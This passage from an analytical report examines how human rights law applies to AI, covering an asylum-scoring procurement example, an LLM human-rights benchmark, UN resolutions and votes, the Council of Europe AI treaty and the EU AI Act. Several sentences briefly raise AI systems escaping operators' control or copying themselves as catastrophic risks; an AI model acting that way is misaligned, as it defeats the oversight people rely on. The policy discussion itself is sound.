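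The ministry then has to act on the ranking. It could give up the credibility score and buy only a tool that finds relevant country reports, or it could ask for a trial on past cases with known outcomes, with separate error rates for each language and nationality. The contract would have to give independent auditors access to the software, stop the vendor from citing trade secrecy to withhold information from an applicant's lawyer, and let the ministry stop using the product without a penalty. If the vendor refuses, or if the trial cannot show how often the tool is wrong about genuine refugees, OHCHR's precautionary approach points towards not buying the scoring function at all, which looks right here.

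If the trial goes well and the ministry proceeds, caseworkers need enough time to read each file and must be free to disagree with the software without having to justify every departure. Forming a view before seeing the score would be safer still. The ministry then tracks how often caseworkers follow the score and how often appeals succeed, and it sets in advance an error rate at which it will suspend the system. Wrongful deportations are the gravest errors but also the hardest to count, because the people deported are unlikely to report back.

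The ministry enters the system in a public register, publishes the assessment, and tells applicants that software helped evaluate their claims. An applicant can see the output, challenge it before an independent reviewer, and stay in the country during the appeal. If auditors later find a fault, the ministry reopens the decisions the fault may have affected, because correcting only future cases would leave earlier applicants without a remedy.

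The vendor has its own responsibility under the Guiding Principles. It should have assessed how the tool would affect refugees before offering it, and should monitor its effects after the sale. A ministry that follows the method makes a better decision and has a written record of its reasons, which a court could later examine.

### What companies do in practice

There is little public evidence of how far AI companies carry out such assessments, and most of it comes from the companies and their advisers. In *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, counts around 100 human rights assessments with technology companies over two decades. That count covers the technology industry in general, and it does not show what the companies changed afterwards or how many firms never commissioned an assessment.

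Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises a June 2025 panel at which Alexandria Walden of Google described the company's dedicated human rights programme, its board's review of human rights risks, and a corporate policy that commits it to the Guiding Principles. Walden added that this did not mean Google was doing it perfectly. Elina Thorström of the telecoms group Telenor described a joint review of human rights, security, privacy and data governance. Both accounts show that large companies can build human rights due diligence into their organisation, but neither is independent evidence that an assessment stopped a product. The Working Group found that, across business more widely, understanding of what AI deployment means for human rights "remains in its early stages".

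An overstretched company or ministry might use a language model for the legal analysis. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy et al., 2026) presents a pilot benchmark that gives some idea of how well that would work. Its realistic scenarios concern the right to water, such as an informal settlement whose standpipes run dry while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The models had to identify the type of failure or breach, choose the treaty provision that applied, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The team ran the tests in May 2026 and repeated each question with the answers in a different order.

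| Model | Overall | Choosing the rule | Ranking the rules | Proposing remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 57.7% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 71.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.8% | 77.4% | 18.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.9% | 49.4% | 2.5% | 53.1% |

The three commercial models usually found the right rule but were less reliable at recognising what had gone wrong, scoring between 47 and 54 per cent on one version of that question. Errors of this kind matter most in practice, because an assessor who misidentifies the problem will probably propose the wrong remedy.

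The results call for caution, partly because the pilot covers only one right and the ranking task has a demanding pass mark. Experts who reviewed the ranking questions gave them a passing grade only 63 per cent of the time. The team scored the remedy answers automatically, using a threshold calibrated on two human graders whose pass-or-fail verdicts agreed hardly more often than chance, so those scores provide little evidence of how well the models performed. Developers have since released stronger models. The benchmark supports having a human rights lawyer check a model's analysis, but it does not measure whether an AI system violates anyone's rights when people use it.

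### Companies are not parties to the treaties

The main objection to the model is that a developer can skip due diligence without breaching any treaty, because the treaties bind states. Even the UN Human Rights Council (2021) only encourages companies to apply the Guiding Principles.

Defenders reply that the gap is in national law and that the duty to protect requires states to close it. OHCHR recommends a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary measures, with supervisory authorities that can investigate companies and order independent audits of high-risk systems. It cites the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive as examples of emerging law.

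The Directive shows the promise and the weakness of this reply. It turns much of the Guiding Principles into legal duties, backed by penalties, and applies to foreign companies with enough revenue in the EU. But the EU has since narrowed it to very large companies and postponed compliance until 2029. It also covers a company's suppliers much more fully than its customers' use of its products, and much of the harm from AI comes from that use.

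Some governments want a treaty on business and human rights. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating one. China voted in favour, while the United States and the EU members of the Council voted against. Negotiators have met every year since 2015 but had still not agreed on a text after their eleventh session, in October 2025. The drafts would require states to make due diligence mandatory and to give victims access to courts, but would not make companies parties to the treaty. This would strengthen the existing model without replacing it.

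At the 2025 panel, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi partly defended weak enforcement, suggesting that companies may look harder for problems if finding one does not automatically bring a penalty. This is plausible for identifying problems, but much less so for acting on them when that means delaying a profitable product and competitors are under no pressure to do the same. Türk has since called self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", in an open letter reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

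The objection does not defeat the model, but it does show that the model depends on national legislation. The Guiding Principles give a tested template to governments willing to legislate, but very little happens when the developer's home government is unwilling. García Salamanca notes that OHCHR's June 2026 recommendations end with an offer of advisory services and include no binding compliance mechanism.

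### Can the method handle rare catastrophes?

In principle, ranking by severity suits catastrophic risk well. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could stop, would rank at or near the top on scale, scope and irremediability. A company that followed the ranking could not set such a harm aside because it had never happened. Many companies that use risk registers would do so, because the registers multiply impact by likelihood and the likelihood looks tiny.

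Severity alone can't distinguish a serious remote risk from a far-fetched one. If an accident that would kill 10 million people has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and almost anyone would want a company to work hard to prevent it. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the expected toll falls to a thousandth of a death, but the accident is just as severe and still outranks a benefits tool that is wrongly cutting off thousands of families today. Advocates who worry that talk of extinction will draw attention away from present harms have a reasonable concern here, and the remedy is to require some evidence of likelihood before a risk enters the ranking.

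OHCHR's 2026 standard supplies part of that requirement. A risk must be foreseeable, and the state must consult the best available science. The precautionary principle then lowers the amount of proof needed before the state acts. But OHCHR applies precaution to deploying AI in areas such as policing and welfare, and does not list training a frontier model. Precaution also needs a risk threshold, and panellists in 2025 were unsure where to set one even for ordinary AI harms. Richard Ringfield of BSR doubted that an approach based on individual rights could capture AI's largest effects, which may fall on whole societies. Kakkar replied that lawyers are already reinterpreting some rights, such as privacy, for groups and communities.

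The later steps of due diligence also lose much of their value. A company tracks its performance by learning from complaints and errors, but the first error of this kind could leave no chance to apply the lesson. The company therefore has to do nearly all the work of identifying the danger and acting on it before release. This requires tests of what a model can do, security against theft, and an advance decision about which results would halt the project. The Guiding Principles give a company reason to do all of this and to report on it publicly. People who understand the models would need to choose the tests and set the stopping point, and a regulator would still need the power to enforce the result.

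## What states have agreed at the United Nations, and how universal the agreement is

Due diligence binds companies only where a government makes it law, so it matters how far governments have accepted the human rights approach to AI themselves. Advocates usually point to UN resolutions, and there are now quite a few. Some come from the Human Rights Council and others from the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit. None of them is binding. (In a number such as 63/15, the first part is the session and the second is the resolution's place in it.)

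### The Council's first resolution on AI alone

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, on what AI means for the promotion and protection of human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, a law professor and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, calls it the first detailed resolution that deals only with AI's effects on human rights.

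Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it. It has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs, which set out the Council's decisions and requests. In the preamble, the Council names the standards it relies on, including both Covenants and the Guiding Principles, and the ways AI could help or harm people. The benefits include better health care, education and research. The harms include discrimination, loss of privacy, interference with free expression and public participation, violence, poor working conditions and damage to the environment. The Council also mentions the neglect of "low-resource" languages, for which developers have little training data.

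In the operative paragraphs, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to AI at every stage from design to use. It asks states to consider human rights when they write rules on AI and to take appropriate measures against harm. It also asks them to allow for different national contexts and capacities, and to help other states take part in regulating AI. According to a Swiss news agency report carried in La Télé's *IA* (2026), states should also ban applications that do not respect human rights, keep human control over decisions involving AI, and establish who is responsible for those decisions. The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and OHCHR must report back within about a year.

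How much these agreements require of states depends on their wording. A ministry can "consider" the effects of a surveillance system and still install it, and it initially decides for itself which measures are appropriate. A request to ban systems that do not respect human rights sounds much firmer, but it leaves open which systems those are and who decides.

Shany's account of the harms listed in the preamble does not mention catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over an AI system or mass-casualty weapons. The closest item is freedom from violence and harm, which could cover an AI catastrophe but could just as easily refer to online abuse. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the High Commissioner had opened the same session by warning delegates about the larger risks.

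The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, which means no member asked for one. This is weaker evidence of support than it sounds. At the previous session, in mid-2026, 25 of 28 texts passed this way, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Sponsors often soften a draft until nobody objects strongly enough to force a vote. A government that still dislikes the result can "dissociate" itself from the consensus, which records its disagreement without blocking the text.

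Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Civil society groups also gave it a mixed reaction in a joint statement in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). They were pleased that the Council had recognised AI's effects on economic and social rights and the environment, and had acknowledged how concentrated the wealth from AI is. But they wanted stronger language on how AI increases harm to groups that already face discrimination, and regretted that the text does too little about AI surveillance and freedom of assembly and association.

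The complaint about surveillance is the most serious of these. European judges have applied human rights law to AI most concretely in cases about watching crowds and protesters, so the Council had plenty of legal reasoning to draw on. But many governments run surveillance systems of this kind and would resist detailed limits on them.

### From new technologies to AI

The Council had adopted four earlier resolutions on new digital technologies that covered AI among other subjects. The first two mostly commissioned research. In 2019 the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of experts that serves as its think tank, to study the opportunities and dangers for human rights. In 2021 it asked OHCHR to consult experts on technical standards and on how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles.

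The 2023 resolution had more substance. Global Partners Digital (2023) reports that the six states leading the negotiations (Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea) chose to focus on AI. According to AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023), the Council called for "adequate explainability" of AI-supported decisions. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, but China and India, the world's two most populous countries, dissociated themselves from it, and China complained of "controversial content".

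According to the UN's record, forty states sponsored the draft of the Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). Thirty-two of them belong to the Council of Europe. The other eight were Brazil, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Morocco, Paraguay, Singapore and South Korea, so only one sponsor was African. Resolution 63/15 had fewer sponsors, but they came from four regions, which makes it harder to dismiss as a European project.

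### The General Assembly and the pull of development

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and it passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution covers only non-military AI. In its strongest clause, which Nover (2024) quotes, the Assembly asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that put people's rights at undue risk.

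According to *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence* (Alper, 2024), China co-sponsored this resolution. It had dissociated itself from the Council's resolution only eight months earlier. The Assembly's framing may partly explain the change. The Assembly presented AI largely as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and education, and treated human rights as a condition on how states pursue them. Later in 2024, China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote.

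Digital rights groups criticized the balance of the March resolution. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI* objects that the resolution relies on technology to solve problems caused by a lack of political will. It also calls for human rights to feature in the passages on development as well as elsewhere in the text. ARTICLE 19's *UN* recommends reading the resolution together with UN texts that deal more directly with human rights, which is sensible advice and implies that the resolution says too little about them.

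The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. States described the Compact as anchored in international law, including human rights law. Its five objectives concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe online space that respects human rights, data governance and AI governance. OHCHR had asked for human rights to be the overarching framework for every topic. The Compact contains a strong general commitment to human rights and mentions them in the title of one objective.

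Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact to rule out UN intervention in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

In the Compact, states promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and the Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The panel assesses evidence about AI's opportunities and risks but does not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and others can discuss how to respond to these opportunities and risks in the Global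 Dialogue on AI Governance. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* criticises the arrangement for leaving significant gaps, particularly on military uses and surveillance.

### What states talked about in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compare the delegations' statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The European Union, Australia and Uruguay each called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building.

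The three scholars conclude that governments are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights. This fairly describes their priorities, but a government can leave that approach out of a short speech without rejecting it. A joint statement by the Group of 77, which includes Uruguay, has to satisfy all its members. Japan has ratified both Covenants, so its silence is unlikely to mean that it opposes human rights law.

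The recurring theme in the statements was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements contained very little about dangers to peace and security and named no suitable forum for dealing with them. This should discourage anyone hoping that the Dialogue will soon produce limits on frontier AI.

The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate in September 2026, up from five in the debate four years earlier and more than had raised human rights. In the remarks that Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes, Rahman asked for AI governance that is "human-centered, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries".

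### Two recorded votes

A recorded vote is better evidence of agreement than consensus, because each delegation has to take a position. In the session that opened in September 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/215, on human rights in the context of digital technologies, by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. Roughly nine in ten UN members voted for it. Its predecessor, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), invoked the Universal Declaration, both Covenants and several of the other core treaties. Resolution 80/215 covers digital technology in general, so a vote in favour does not commit a government to any particular rule on AI.

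States were much more divided on 25 November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft treats the UN as a meeting place for governments to discuss civilian AI and its use in development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the reasons governments gave. The United States argued that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections.

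Russia presented the draft as a defence of countries that do not want a few powers to dominate them. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain states and corporations, according to a report on the Russian state news site Vesti (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).

The reasons states gave on 25 November were mostly about procedure, influence and resources, so the vote is poor evidence of a split over human rights. It does show that states disagree about who should shape AI rules and where, and a shared commitment to human rights law does not settle this.

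### What the United States and China have not ratified

Ratifying a treaty is a stronger commitment than voting for a resolution, because the state accepts legal duties and must report to a committee of experts. More than 170 states have joined each Covenant, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, have each ratified only one.

| | Civil and political rights | Economic, social and cultural rights |
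|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |

A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but does not owe the duties in it.

These gaps matter for AI. China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which contains the articles on privacy, expression and assembly that people would use against AI surveillance. That covenant also contains the right to life, the most likely treaty basis for a duty to prevent a catastrophe. The United States has not ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. That right is close to what developing countries asked for in Geneva.

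The Senate also limited the effect of ratification in the United States by declaring that the Covenant's main articles are not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. Neither country allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but both have ratified the treaties against torture and racial discrimination, and customary law also binds them.

The UN has one procedure that covers every member regardless of which treaties it has ratified. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question each other about their human rights records every few years and make recommendations. The United States did not take part in its review in November 2025. In ISHR's statement, civil society groups describe persistent non-cooperation by the United States and Nicaragua, and want the Human Rights Council to debate it before the current review cycle ends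 in 2027. China does take part, so it is more cooperative than the United States on this measure, though taking part does not mean that a government acts on the recommendations.

American policy has changed a good deal since 2024, when the United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution. A government can withdraw its political support for a UN text much more easily than it can leave a treaty, so a list of sponsors may not reflect lasting support.

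Support for the Council itself is also less than universal. The United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 12 Draft Resolutions* records that in 2023 an Assembly committee approved a resolution on the Council's annual report by 109 votes to 4, with 63 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, Nicaragua and Russia voted against it. The abstentions suggest that many states that accept human rights law are wary of the Council, though some may have abstained for technical reasons.

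### Less money for more work

The UN is giving its human rights bodies work on AI while cutting their resources. In July 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted a decision on how to carry out its mandates during the UN's liquidity crisis (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session*, 2025). According to ISHR, by October 2026 savings measures had reduced reporting and resources for the special procedures, affecting about one in four thematic mandates. The UN also faces a major restructuring, Velez writes in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026).

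For AI this probably means fewer country visits and letters to companies, and slower reports on a technology that changes every few months. Technical staff who can examine AI systems are expensive, and AI companies can pay them far more than the UN can.

Lack of money also limits who can take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because the poorest countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, which will meet in New York in May 2027. Even when a forum is open to every government, those that can afford to send experts can end up making most of the contributions.

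### Broad assent or vague wording?

On a favourable reading, human rights law has more support than any other basis for global AI rules. A total of 174 states voted for resolution 80/215, and similar numbers have joined each Covenant. The G7 and the OECD have AI principles but limited membership. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. Joining an organisation is a bigger step than voting for a resolution, so comparing those two numbers is a little unfair, but the Covenants involve legal commitments and have several times as many parties as China's organisation has signatories.

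If a government will not explain a benefits algorithm, critics can quote the government's own commitments and go straight to asking whether the algorithm complies with them.

Sceptics reply that governments agree because the wording leaves them free to do as they like. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes in *International* that the precise obligations on AI in international law are still vague, and notes that the Assembly left much of the detail to national regulation in 2024. Chatham House found in 2023 that most national AI strategies did not engage with human rights in depth, which is hard to reconcile with a strong commitment to them.

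Governments can support the 2024 clause on systems that cannot comply with human rights law and still disagree about which systems it covers. A government that scans protesters' faces can maintain that its system complies while another government bans the same system, and no UN court can decide which is right.

An agreement can be useful even if its wording is vague. The Universal Declaration was also general and non-binding, and it led to treaties and eventually to rulings like those on SyRI and Glukhin. However, the Covenants were not adopted until 18 years after the Declaration, and they took another ten years to enter into force. In Europe, much of the law was made precise by courts with binding authority, and there is no global equivalent.

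The supporters have a good case on the starting point. Most governments accept that human rights apply to AI and that they have to answer questions in those terms, and other frameworks would have to build that agreement from nothing. But the sceptics are right about specific rules. We can infer very little from this agreement about whether the same governments would accept a particular test for dangerous capabilities or a power to halt a training run, because nobody has asked them to vote on either.

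### Whose priorities?

An older objection is that human rights law reflects Western priorities. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The UN had only 58 members then, and colonial powers still ruled most of Africa. For AI, the objection is that rich countries concentrate on privacy and bias in systems they already have, while many poorer countries lack the computing power, data and trained people to build or even use such systems. The Group of 77's statement in Geneva fits this account.

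The history is more mixed than the objection suggests. Newly independent African and Asian states pushed for the 1965 treaty against racial discrimination, which the Assembly adopted before either Covenant. Human rights law also covers health, education and work. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) reaffirms that all rights are universal and indivisible. The Council adopted it under an agenda item that expressly includes the right to development.

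Governments from the global South have also made the case for human rights in AI. Brazil and Morocco helped lead the 2023 negotiations. In April 2024 the Permanent Representatives of The Gambia, Luxembourg and the Republic of Korea gave the Council's president a discussion paper, *Human Rights* (2024), that presents human rights as universal standards for AI. It asks how the Council can promote them and help prevent a deeper digital divide, so it treats the two aims as compatible.

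In the November 2026 debate, developing countries complained largely about participation. Cuba said they needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Both positions object to a system in which a few countries write the rules, and a government can hold either without rejecting human rights law.

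Resolution 63/15 goes some way to meet these concerns. In its preamble, the Council calls for capacity-building, technology transfer and access to open models so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions about AI. But the resolution does not oblige any government or company to provide chips, money or software, and without them the promise of access may seem empty to a poor country. Anyone can download and modify open models, which helps a university in Lusaka but also makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Human rights law gives weight to both access and safety but does not specify how a state should trade one against the other.

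## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and the EU AI Act

UN resolutions leave each government to decide what respecting human rights requires of it. European lawmakers have tried to settle more of this in two texts meant to be binding. One is a treaty from the Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court. The other is the AI Act, a law of the European Union, a separate body with 27 member states. The treaty stays close to human rights law throughout, but the AI Act does so only in part, and its rules for the most capable models differ considerably from its rules for welfare offices and police forces.

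### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. All 46 members took part in the drafting, along with the EU and 11 other states. Data Phoenix, a website on AI, lists these as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay, and adds that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations were closely involved. Neither China, India nor any African state took part. Countries that did not take part can join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

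The treaty's principles resemble those in AI ethics codes: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its current laws adequate can leave them unchanged. The provision on innovation is weaker still, only calling on governments to provide, as appropriate, controlled settings where developers can test AI under official supervision.

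The duty on risk has more substance. Every party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and probability of harm, and must apply repeatedly over a system's life. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use. Because the treaty counts probability as well as severity, it avoids a weakness of the UN's due diligence model, under which a very unlikely disaster can take priority over a common injustice. But the treaty sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and each government decides when testing is appropriate.

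Parties to the treaty must ensure that people can complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. The claimants in The Hague, who never learned how SyRI scored anyone, lacked this kind of information. These duties apply only as far as a state's international obligations already require a remedy, so they make an existing right easier to use without creating a new one.

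The Council of Europe treaty addresses bans in a single sentence, which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators named no such use. A government that scans crowds of protesters could meet this requirement by assessing its own system and deciding that it is acceptable.

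### Companies, defence and missing ratifications

The treaty gives governments a choice about how to deal with private companies. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, they must "address risks and impacts", and each party declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act. Other measures must still fit the treaty's purpose, but a government that wants to protect its AI industry could probably justify fairly weak ones.

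A less noticed gap is that the treaty does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer may test its most capable model internally for months, and during that time the model could escape its operators' control or someone could steal it. A party could argue that the treaty applies because testing such a model could interfere with people's rights, but nothing obliges a reluctant party to read it that way. Parties do have to exchange information, as appropriate, about serious risks that come up in research.

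A party to the treaty need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely and attaches no such condition.

The AI Act has a similar exclusion. *Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The legislators explain in *Recital 24*, from the same copy, that this is partly because public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. It adds that the effect may be limited, because other laws still apply and because national security is hard to distinguish from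 ordinary public security. The word "exclusively" also narrows the exception, so if an intelligence service and an ordinary police force share a face recognition system, the police should still have to follow the Act.

Neither exclusion suspends the European Convention on Human Rights, so someone wronged by a security service can still go to court, but without the risk assessments and technical documentation that could prove the claim. Neither the treaty nor the Act follows OHCHR's advice to extend due diligence to the armed forces.

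A Conference of the Parties, made up of governments, will monitor the treaty. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Independent experts have no seats on it, individuals cannot bring complaints to it, and no court can make final rulings on the treaty. Each party must also set up independent oversight at home, with adequate powers, expertise and resources, and this duty may matter more than the Conference's monitoring. The treaty forbids almost all reservations, so a government generally cannot join and opt out of the articles it dislikes, although it can leave the treaty at any time.

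All this is hypothetical for now because the treaty is not in force. According to Overheid.nl, 20 states and the EU had signed it as of 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded that ratification on 15 May 2026. The treaty will enter into force three to four months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it.

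### Bans and impact assessments in the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is law, although parts of it do not apply yet. It refers to "fundamental rights", the EU's term for the rights in its Charter, which overlap heavily with those in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Most of the references to fundamental rights are in the rules on systems.

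The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices in the highest risk category. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

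The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth ban in July 2026. Human rights law shaped this ban while legislators were still writing it. They accepted that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justified it much as a court would, by arguing that it is prescribed by law, protects the rights of others, and is proportionate. To keep it proportionate, they limited the part on intimate images to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. A company whose image generator has some other purpose breaks the ban only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

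Below the bans come high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Some organisations that use these systems must first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is probably the Act's most direct borrowing from human rights practice. Under the rule set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

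- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that polices products.

A ministry that wanted to use software to score asylum claims would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. This would be less demanding than the UN's due diligence model, because Article 27 does not oblige the ministry to consult refugees, publish its findings or give up the software if the findings are bad. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that member states can demand more rigorous scrutiny.

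The ministry also has more time to comply, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 27, by 16 months for uses like this one. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators said the main reasons for the delay were that national authorities were late in setting up and that the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. The European Parliament records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. A public authority whose system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then.

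In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but still describes the Omnibus changes as more cosmetic than real, a way for the EU to gain time.

### A separate regime for the most capable models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk is specific to highly capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

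The Act identifies models that pose systemic risk mainly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a hundred times the figure in the European Commission's guidelines for what counts as a general-purpose model. The higher threshold is under review.

According to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a developer whose model is above the threshold must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor and report serious incidents; and keep the model adequately secure.

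*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act includes among its possible dangers lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. EU law therefore names both weapons uplift and loss of control, which the Human Rights Council's resolution on AI two years later did not. The recital is explanatory, however, and imposes no duties of its own.

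These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and fines are possible from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change either date. Only the European Commission enforces the duties, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | |
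| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New in 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and asylum, with rights impact assessments | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

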